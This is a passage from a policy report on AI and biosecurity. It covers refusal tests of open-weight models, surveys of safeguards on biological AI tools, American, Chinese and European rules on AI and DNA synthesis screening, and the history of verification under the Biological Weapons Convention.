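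Marshall and colleagues measured how often models refused requests, which is not a measure of uplift. They did not score whether answers were accurate or complete, so a model that rarely refused but gave poor answers would look dangerous in their results. They made direct requests and did not try to defeat the safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists requests in languages other than English as future work, and Chinese models may well behave differently in Chinese.

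In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. This broadly agrees with the SecureBio results, although CAISI used a private set of questions. Like SecureBio, CAISI measured how willing models were to answer and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were accurate.

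CAISI tested the models under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models with all the safeguards that the public encounters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may apply to its online service. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, this is a fair test of what anyone can download, but it does not show how responsibly Z.ai runs its service. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

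GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in an independent test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SecureBio measured a refusal rate of 33 per cent for the same model. The tasks differed, so the results do not necessarily conflict, but the gap is a reason not to write any single refusal rate into an agreement. Governments would first have to agree on which requests a model should refuse.

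### Biological AI tools

The evidence on biological AI tools is thinner and comes mostly from surveys of what developers have published. Two widely cited figures come from separate surveys, and both are easy to misread. One is that only 3 per cent of 375 tools have any safeguards, and the other is that 61.5 per cent of the highest-risk tools are fully open.

The first figure probably comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which reported that fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 biological models had safeguards such as filtered training data or restricted access. A larger, later survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, found documented safeguards in a similar share, 3.2 per cent of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading general language models. Without that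 group, the share falls to 1.4 per cent.

The remaining models are not necessarily dangerous. Nearly half of the models surveyed are tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and many of these tools may need no safeguards. Epoch AI also used AI to extract most of the information from scientific papers. People checked every safeguard the AI found, but they may have missed some that it overlooked. On the other hand, the survey counts safeguards whether or not they work, and users can sometimes undo them when the developer has published the model's weights.

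The second figure comes from an index in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 advanced tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of them "Red", meaning of high concern, and marks another 15 for case-by-case assessment. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* adds that eight of the 13 are open-source, which gives the 61.5 per cent. Because the percentage is based on only 13 tools, it would change by almost eight points if one more or one fewer were open-source.

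The index is still the more useful survey for a negotiator because it draws attention to a small group of tools. Asking the makers of perhaps a few dozen tools to assess the risk before release, and to restrict access where necessary, is much more practical than asking every university to protect every protein model, which would be expensive and largely pointless. However, the index is based on expert judgement of what the tools could do, and does not measure how much they have helped anyone do harm.

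The United States and China together account for most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, so an agreement between them would cover much of the field. About 29 per cent of the models for which the survey had developer information came from international collaborations. These collaborations give scientists channels for spreading good practice, but they also make purely national control harder. Universities build most of these tools, so talks confined to governments and large AI companies would leave out many of the people who decide whether to release them.

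### Why one country's release concerns every country

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that users can also remove the model's safeguards. For this reason, CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. A high refusal rate in an open-weight model would discourage casual users but not determined, technically competent ones.

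In seminar slides published by ACHS (2026), a health-security centre in Asia, RAND Europe researchers describe the spread of openly released biological tools as rapid and irreversible. They add that developers can build many such tools with modest computing power and open data. Limits on advanced chips would therefore do less to contain biological tools than to contain the largest language models.

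How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, which largely determines how long a closed model's safeguards can keep its abilities out of general reach. An estimate from 2024, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Estimates from 2026 are shorter:

- Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of about eight months for a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April.
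- CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies about six months.
- SecureBio gives a general figure of around four months.

These numbers measure general ability rather than biological ability. CAISI combines results from many tests into a single score, and the tests it used for GLM-5.2 covered software, cybersecurity, mathematics and general science. A model that is six months behind overall could be further behind in biology, or less far behind. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading American models on biological tasks, which suggests that the general figures are not badly wrong for biology.

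If they are roughly right, a dangerous ability that appears first in a well-guarded American model may be freely available within a year. OpenAI began applying its High safeguards to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by June 2026 anyone could download a Chinese model with general abilities similar to those of GPT-5's successor. Nobody has shown that this model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and the Boston trial is a reason to doubt that it gives them much. But if governments wait for proof that a downloadable model gives such help, they will have no way to withdraw it.

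Since open models and outbreaks both cross borders, each government has a direct interest in others' decisions about model releases. But Özcan and colleagues found no common standard across the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

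## Comparison of American, Chinese and European rules

The lack of a common standard for releasing models reflects wider differences between national rules. China, the United States and the European Union all have rules that touch on AI and biological risk, but their binding rules apply to different groups. China regulates laboratories and public AI services, the United States mainly attaches conditions to research funding, and the EU regulates developers of the most capable general models. Governments could align some of these rules without a treaty if the rules require the same thing in practice as well as in wording.

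### Common ground in American and Chinese documents

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read American and Chinese policy documents in the original languages to look for common ground. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, an executive order, technical standards, and white papers and model reports from companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its domestic audience.

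The researchers read the documents line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance measure discussed, which gave 430 quotations. They rated the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the material diverged. Two researchers rated each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often raters agreed, so the ratings are informed judgements.

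The overlap between the United States and China was strong on only two risks, unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes biological weapons, and weak on privacy. The two countries agreed less about remedies, with moderate overlap on model evaluations, outside audits and registration, and weak overlap on risk assessments, disclosure and liability. The weak overlap on risk assessments and disclosure is discouraging because a biosecurity norm for AI would probably need both.

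American and Chinese documents agree somewhat more on biological risks than on the wider category that includes them. Siddiqui and colleagues find "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although American documents mention them more often. The Chinese evidence is thin, however. In 2024 a standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. A state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but grouped the subject with gambling and pornography as illegal content.

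Two governments could both truthfully announce that they test models for biological risk and still find each other's results useless, because their tests may measure different things. A test for illegal content checks whether a model produces forbidden text, not how much the model would help someone cause biological harm. A model might fail such a test by repeating textbook facts that add little risk, or pass it by avoiding certain terms while still giving useful help.

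American and Chinese registration rules have also differed in what they cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. China's registry covers services that could mobilise the public, such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots. The study rates the overlap as moderate, but a large model for designing proteins would have fallen under the American rule and probably not the Chinese one.

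The choice of documents also limits the comparison. Companies supplied almost half of the Chinese quotations but only 12 per cent of the American ones, while 85 per cent of the American quotations came from the executive branch. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between companies and governments. The American side also relies heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the study acknowledges. The Chinese documents stop in mid-2024, shortly before China published guidance that explicitly discusses biological weapons. The study therefore probably overstates how much current American policy requires of AI developers and understates China's official concern about biology.

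### Chinese rules

That guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which also comes from TC260. The first version, from September 2024, warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0, published a year later, adds that models learn relevant theory from broad training data and that extremists or terrorists might exploit it. The framework, now at version 3.0, is not binding, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Chinese companies still have reason to follow it, since official guidance in China often foreshadows binding requirements. It also shows foreign negotiators that the Chinese authorities already recognize terrorist misuse as a danger.

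China's binding rules on biology are older and stricter. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers infectious disease, laboratories, genetic resources, bioterrorism and biological weapons in a single statute. It classifies biotechnology research and development as high, medium or low risk according to its potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. Anyone who buys equipment or biological materials on a control list must register them so that officials can trace them, and private individuals may not buy or keep them.

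The risk tiers might extend to biological AI tools, because designing a dangerous sequence on a computer is arguably a form of biotechnology research. But legislators did not write the tiers for such tools, and a university that wants to release a design model will find little in the statute about which tier applies. Chinese regulators could settle the question with detailed rules under the existing law, which would be quicker than passing a new one.

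Some of China's biosecurity rules are meant to protect the country from foreigners more than from terrorists. In November 2026 the National Health Commission revised its rules on human genetic resources, which include tissue containing DNA and the information derived from it. *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that foreign organisations may not collect these resources in China. They need a Chinese partner to use them in research, and any international project needs the commission's approval. The rules show that "biosecurity" in Chinese policy includes keeping biological data away from rivals, even where this has little to do with pathogens. American and Chinese officials could therefore have quite different threats in mind when they discuss biosecurity.

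### American rules

American policy also treats rival countries as a source of biological risk. In his order of 5 May 2025 on the safety and security of biological research, President Trump told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. Such research can make pathogens more harmful or transmissible. In July 2026 the White House issued a broader policy on high-risk life-science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, who counts international research without appropriate oversight among work too risky to pursue.

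Such restrictions may prevent accidents in poorly supervised laboratories. They also make it harder to fund joint projects, through which scientists in two countries learn about each other's safety practices and get to know people they could call in an emergency.

The main federal document on AI is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Most of it is about speeding up American AI development, but a short section on biosecurity proposes that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. It also proposes enforcement in place of voluntary promises, and a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. The plan assigns CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested GLM-5.2, to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including biological ones.

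The plan states policy and places no duties on AI developers. CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models by agreement, and no federal law requires a company to submit a model for testing or delay its release after a bad result. Some states have gone further. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons.

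The voluntary approach makes American promises to other countries less reliable. If the United States agreed with China that developers should test models for biological risk before release, it would depend on companies' willingness to comply. China could impose the same requirement through the approvals that public AI services already need, although a model published only as downloadable weights might not count as such a service.

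### European and British rules

The European Union places the most direct legal duties on AI developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

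The Act's main text refers to systemic risk in general, but a code of practice published in July 2025 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four kinds that developers of these models must always assess. Developers may meet their legal duties in another way, but the code shows what European regulators expect. The first published list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developer.

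The EU AI Act's duties apply to chatbots much more than to biological AI tools. Most biological design tools are too specialised to count as general-purpose models, and the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The EU regulates the systems that a layperson might consult but leaves out many of the tools that RAND's index rates as high concern.

It is also unclear how much the law has changed models' behaviour. Mistral's models were among the most permissive in SecureBio's comparison. They may fall below the computing threshold, or the company may have judged the risk acceptable. In either case, a foreign government could not treat the strictness of European law as evidence that a European model has strong safeguards.

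The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models with the developers' consent, much as CAISI does, and cannot block a release. The two bodies can compare methods easily because they work in similar ways, but neither could promise another government that it will test every dangerous model.

### Synthesis screening in the United States

Rules on synthesis screening are more specific than rules on AI models, which makes them easier to compare. Private companies began the practice, with developers producing screening software in the mid-2000s, and American policy then grew through a series of reactions to events (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), the department's voluntary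 guidance recommends checking the legitimacy of everyone who receives a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and keeping records of each transfer.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's protocol closely mirrors this guidance, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA synthesis company, calls the protocol "largely an honor system". He points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, and a company that skips it may win the business that a careful competitor turns away.

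In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, only from companies that screened. Companies were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, with changes due in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

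The table compares this policy with the main Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. Most details of the policy come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

| | Federal policy, November 2026 | Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| **Status in mid-November 2026** | Issued; takes effect in stages until October 2027 | Introduced; Congress has not passed it |
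| **Who must comply** | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers | Every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to buyers in the United States |
| **Is screening compulsory for suppliers?** | Only if they want federally funded customers | Yes |
| **Customer checks** | Suppliers verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years | Suppliers verify identity and legitimacy, with quicker review for established institutions |
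| **Shortest sequence screened** | 50 nucleotides | Not specified |
| **Benchtop machines** | New machines must refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised | Makers and sellers have the same duties as DNA suppliers |
| **Outside checks** | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests screening systems and suppliers | Audits, and test orders at random intervals |
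| **Penalties** | Loss of funding, up to five years without eligibility, and possible action for fraud | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation |

The policy's biggest advance is that NIST, the federal standards agency, will test suppliers, which could previously vouch for themselves. A single researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases. Lowering the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 makes screening stricter, but it will probably cause more false alarms because a short sequence is more likely to resemble a harmless organism's by chance.

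The policy's main weakness is that it covers only buyers with federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and so, probably, could a terrorist group. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An administration can also change the policy without Congress.

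*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, includes further objections from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considers the 50-nucleotide minimum a remaining gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, since the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back old machines. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will receive enough money for so much work in so little time. Underfunding would also matter abroad, because foreign regulators will rely on NIST's certificates only if its tests are thorough.

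The Senate bill would remove the distinction between public and private buyers. Companies would also report worrying orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and could detect patterns no single company would notice. Regulators would have to review the rules at least every two years, and could use a fast procedure to add newly recognised dangers to the list of sequences. That provision matters for AI because new design tools may produce hazards faster than ordinary rule-making can respond.

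Under the bill's definition of a supplier, a Chinese or European company that sells to an American laboratory would have to comply, but an American company that sells only abroad would not. The bill also does not make clear whether a company that serves both markets must screen its foreign orders. NTI wants Congress to state that the duties cover sales to foreign customers. Without such a clause, the United States could be asking other countries to protect Americans while promising them less protection in return.

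The bill has wide support. Senator Cotton's office lists three companies in the field, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, among its endorsers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers were among the signatories of the letter of 3 June 2026, which Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News published as *Open Letter: In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. FAI, one of the letter's organisers, reports these signatures in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

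Some of this support is self-interested. Synthesis companies that already screen would benefit from a law that imposes the same expense on their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the main policy challenges. But self-interest can make an agreement last, since companies that gain from a rule will defend it.

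*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) described screening in February as a rare issue with genuine bipartisan momentum. Nine months later, the bill had still not become law. A House bill, H.R. 10197, also has sponsors from both parties. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, and NTI is already urging action in the next Congress. California is considering its own bill, AB 1864, though Gammack argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Foreign governments may reasonably hesitate to rely on an American promise of a national law if agreement among parties, scientists and industry has not been enough to produce one.

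### Screening in Europe and China

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies supplying the EU market. Unlike the American policy, it would also cover orders from privately funded buyers. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve it before it becomes law, and they may change it considerably. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

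China has no national law requiring synthesis companies to screen every order, but its Biosecurity Law provides much of the basis for one, including control lists and a duty to keep listed materials traceable. Such a law would require fewer changes from BGI and GenScript than from smaller Chinese suppliers because they belong to the international consortium.

Chinese law controls who may do risky work and who may own listed equipment, regardless of who is paying, but it does not give synthesis companies a common test of what their screening must detect. The United States is developing such a test, but its policy does not cover privately funded buyers. China could adopt a similar test, and the United States could apply its rules regardless of funding, without either government changing its general approach to regulation.

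### Compatible rules without a treaty

A common technical standard would be the least demanding form of cooperation. American, Chinese and European standards bodies belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a standard for gene synthesis in 2024 that includes screening. Hopkins recommends that American rules align with ISO standards and build on the benchmarks that NIST is developing. Governments could cite the same standard in their own laws, as they already do for many industrial products.

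A standard can specify the procedure a company must follow or the result it must achieve. A required result is more useful to rival governments. Two companies can follow the same procedure and differ greatly in how many dangerous orders they catch, because one has better software or a more complete database. If both must detect a minimum share of the same test sequences, their governments can compare them whatever software they use.

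Some of the tools for such a test already exist. EBRC (2025), an American consortium for engineering biology, reports that NIST's set of test sequences has proved effective and that industry generally supports the passing thresholds. It also wants the definition of a sequence of concern to go beyond lists of regulated organisms and reflect how hazardous a sequence is. This would help with AI-designed sequences, which may not closely resemble anything on a list. It would also make agreement between countries easier, because a sequence that is dangerous to people is dangerous in every country, while governments draw up their lists partly for national reasons, such as protecting local crops.

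Anyone who knows which sequences are in a shared test learns something about what screening systems miss. As with tests of AI models, governments could agree on the pass mark and the difficulty while each keeps its own sequences secret. Each would have to trust that the other side's test is as hard as agreed, but they could check this by occasionally exchanging a few retired sequences through a neutral body.

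Money should not be a serious obstacle to screening. AEI names several free tools, including the Common Mechanism from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, so small suppliers do not have to develop their own software. Staff time is a larger burden, because someone has to investigate each flagged order and decide whether the customer has a good reason for it.

Mutual recognition would go further than a common standard. Each government would accept the other's certificates, so a supplier approved in Europe could serve federally funded American laboratories without a second audit. The rules would not have to be identical, but each side would have to believe the other enforces its own. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU are the obvious candidates to start with, once more of them have binding rules.

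Full recognition between the United States and China is unlikely, largely because of customer checks. An American supplier cannot easily judge whether a little-known Chinese laboratory is legitimate, and a Chinese supplier has the same difficulty with little-known American ones. Under the American policy, suppliers also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Beijing would probably object if companies in China had to report Chinese customers to a foreign police force, and Washington would object to the reverse.

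The two governments could separate the parts of screening that they can check from those that require trust. Software gives the same result wherever it runs, so either side can repeat a test if it doubts the other's certificate. Customer checks rely on local records and judgement, so each government could keep responsibility for those on its own territory. It could confirm to a foreign supplier that a laboratory exists and is allowed to do the work, without explaining how it knows. This would fall short of full recognition, but it would help honest scientists buy from abroad and would make false identities harder to use.

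Hopkins sees access to the American market as another way screening could spread, through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. A foreign company that wants American customers would adopt American rules, and might then apply them to all its orders for convenience. The incentive is strong for large exporters, which mostly screen already, but weak for small suppliers that sell only at home, whose checks may most need improving. Market access can therefore supplement but not replace national laws in China and elsewhere.

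Aligning the rules for AI models would be harder. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss evaluations of dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, and that standards bodies deal only with commercial safety. Screening belongs partly to both categories, since it has a security purpose but consists largely of quality control in an ordinary industry. Governments would do better to leave it to the standards bodies, where engineers can settle technical questions without waiting for relations between governments to improve. For models, officials could begin by agreeing on what a biological evaluation should measure, because Chinese and American evaluations may currently measure different things.

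Some activities fall outside all the major systems. For example, a university could use private money to build a powerful biological design tool and publish its weights. The American funding conditions might not apply, the EU's duties for general-purpose models probably would not, and China's registry is meant for services that influence the public. If someone used the tool to design something dangerous, any of these rules might first apply when they ordered the physical DNA, and only if the supplier had to screen orders.

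## The Biological Weapons Convention from 1969 to 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention has to restrain governments as well as the companies and scientists that national laws restrain. Its first fifty years are the best evidence of how rivals behave when they promise to give up a biological capability but cannot check each other's compliance. The superpowers agreed on the promise quickly, but by 2022 every attempt to add verification had failed, partly because of the nature of biology and partly because governments and companies had secrets to protect.

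### Why a ban without inspection was acceptable

The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme from 1943 until November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended it unconditionally. The programme was costing about $300 million a year by then. Nixon justified the decision by saying that the weapons had massive and unpredictable effects and might cause epidemics that nobody could control. The United States also ended the programme because it had more to gain from a general ban than from its own stockpile. It could deter attacks with nuclear weapons, whereas biological weapons were cheap enough for much weaker countries to acquire.

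Nixon had concluded that biological weapons were not worth having, so he gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision also helped advance a 1968 British proposal to negotiate on biological weapons before chemical ones. The Soviet Union at first opposed separating the two but dropped its objection in March 1971, and that August the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the convention.

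Earlier drafts included limited provisions for dealing with suspected violations. Negotiators removed them, and attempts to restore them failed at the UN General Assembly in 1971 and at the first review conference in 1980, where Sweden led the effort. Cold War politics made inspections very hard to agree on, and some officials thought they would be unnecessary or ineffective. The United States could tolerate a treaty without inspections because the Soviet Union seemed unlikely to gain much against a nuclear power by cheating. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the temptation to arm secretly looked so small that an agreement needed little monitoring.

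### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet leadership evidently valued the weapons more highly. The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, yet it greatly expanded its secret programme at about the time it signed. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that provided cover for research, development and production. The whole programme eventually employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred sites and is the largest known.

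In 1979 an outbreak killed between 65 and 100 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory, but they could not investigate on site and did not organise a joint response. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that military work had been the cause. Two years later a team of American and Russian scientists published a study showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

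The admission took 13 years and came only after the government responsible had ceased to exist. Few secret programmes will produce evidence as conspicuous as dozens of deaths in a large city. The case also shows a limit to any promise to warn other states of incidents, including those involving AI, because a government has the strongest reason to lie when a truthful report would expose a violation.

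### Why the trilateral visits broke down

American and British intelligence services had collected a good deal of evidence by the mid-1980s, but political leaders did not act on it until late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to see for themselves. The British weapons expert David Kelly took part in the visits and described them in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (Kelly, Rissanen and others, 2002).

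In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes. Their hosts closed some laboratories to them on the pretext of quarantine, and senior officials contradicted what technical staff had just admitted. Months of negotiation over the terms of access had given the institutes time to remove evidence and prepare cover stories.

Moscow also demanded visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, where it found derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly thinks this reciprocity was the first thing to erode American and British confidence, because it drew attention away from the Soviet programme, though he concedes that it also kept the process going.

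In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia formalised the visits. Russia declared that it had ended its offensive research and agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The three governments also planned working groups on past programmes, joint work on defence and exchanges of scientists, but carried out only the non-military visits. American and British experts visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of them. These signs included production plants in hardened buildings and safety equipment far beyond what the sites' declared work required.

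The process then stalled because Russia would not open its military sites, where the visitors believed the programme was centred. Russia also defined each site by its legal ownership, so a visitor could enter one institute and be turned away from the building next door. The United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their own past programmes in 1994, and Russia's account later that year fell far short of what they expected in return. By then the dispute was competing with other US-Russian business that looked easier to settle. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer.

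American companies had also become hostile to inspection. In February 1994 Russian experts visited two sites belonging to the drug manufacturer Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits probably did not harm Pfizer's commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry, and he counts its reaction among the causes of the American decision against a verification protocol in 2001. The British company Evans Medical received a similar visit in March 1994 and coped well, with government advisers helping it prepare. The contrast suggests that governments could reduce some of the commercial objection to inspection by helping companies prepare, though one British success is weak evidence.

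Although the visits collapsed, they confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, encouraged Yeltsin to admit past violations, and led to the dismantling of some equipment. But the inspectors knew where to go and what to ask largely because of defectors. Inspection worked as a way to test intelligence, and the same teams probably would not have uncovered the programme without that intelligence.

American aid to former Soviet weapons institutes lasted longer than the visits. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that American participants came to see the personal and institutional ties this aid created as a potentially powerful safeguard against the spread of weapons expertise. But the aid still depended on trust between the governments. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2002) noted that a dispute over Russia's chemical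 and biological declarations had virtually suspended the wider American programme for securing Soviet weapons twice that year.

### The search for verification

While the visits were under way, the Convention's members began to consider a system that would apply to all of them. In 1991 they set up an expert group, VEREX, to identify and examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". That wording postponed the political question of whether to adopt any of the measures.

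VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some required no visit, such as monitoring scientific publications, collecting declarations and watching sites by satellite. Others took place on site, including interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts considered how much information each measure would yield, whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial confidentiality.

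Their report of September 1993 found that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention and could, to varying degrees, increase confidence that states were complying. Greater confidence is useful even without proof, and the later dispute was largely about whether a protocol had to prove compliance or only increase confidence in it.

In 1994 a special conference of the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate referred only to "possible verification measures", though the conference recognised that effective verification could reinforce the Convention (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group met 24 times from 1995. By 2001 its draft had grown to 343 pages and was full of disputed passages, and its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a shorter compromise text.

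The table shows what Tóth's text would have changed. It is based on a comparison in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* by Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), who strongly supported the text.

| | Convention alone | Convention with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Confidence-building measures, which are patchy and vary in quality | Compulsory, with measures to make states submit them |
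| **Checks on declarations** | None | Analysis by a new organisation, visits to randomly selected sites, and further visits to clear up doubts |
| **Suspected violations** | Consultation under Article V, or a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI | Consultation, followed if necessary by an investigation |
| **Investigation of a suspicious outbreak or attack** | Possible UN inquiry, if the state concerned invites it | Field investigation |
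| **Investigation of a suspect facility** | None | Facility investigation |

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the text and that no changes would make it acceptable. His statement, which the State Department published in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), mixes two kinds of objection.

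Some of Mahley's objections concerned biology itself. Factories that can make the main ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, so inspectors can list and visit them all. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would visit only a sample of the declared sites, which were themselves a sample of the relevant ones. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and added that most visits would take place in countries unlikely to have weapons.

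Suppose that a country has 5,000 capable sites and declares 50, and that inspectors visit five of the declared sites each year. A weapons project placed at random among the 5,000 would have a one in 1,000 chance of a visit in any year. A government that deliberately chose an undeclared site would face no routine visits there.

Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had described other difficulties to Congress two weeks earlier (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). Outsiders can rarely determine the purpose of biological work without human sources. A biological weapons programme also needs far less material than a chemical one and can fit inside an ordinary building, so satellites can detect little.

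Mahley's remaining objections would have applied even if inspection worked perfectly. He argued that a plant's capacity and layout could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and that declarations and visits would expose American biodefence, the largest programme any participant had described. He also refused to let the protocol weaken export controls, which some delegations wanted to abolish in return for accepting inspections.

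The objection about defence secrets soon became more concrete. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects, one of which involved building and testing a model of a Soviet biological bomblet. The government called the work defensive and therefore legal. Jenni Rissanen, who followed the negotiations in Geneva, reports in *Verification Yearbook 2002* that the United States had apparently left the projects out of its yearly declarations. The disclosure shows that Washington had specific secrets to protect, though it does not prove that it rejected the protocol for that reason.

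### The replies from supporters

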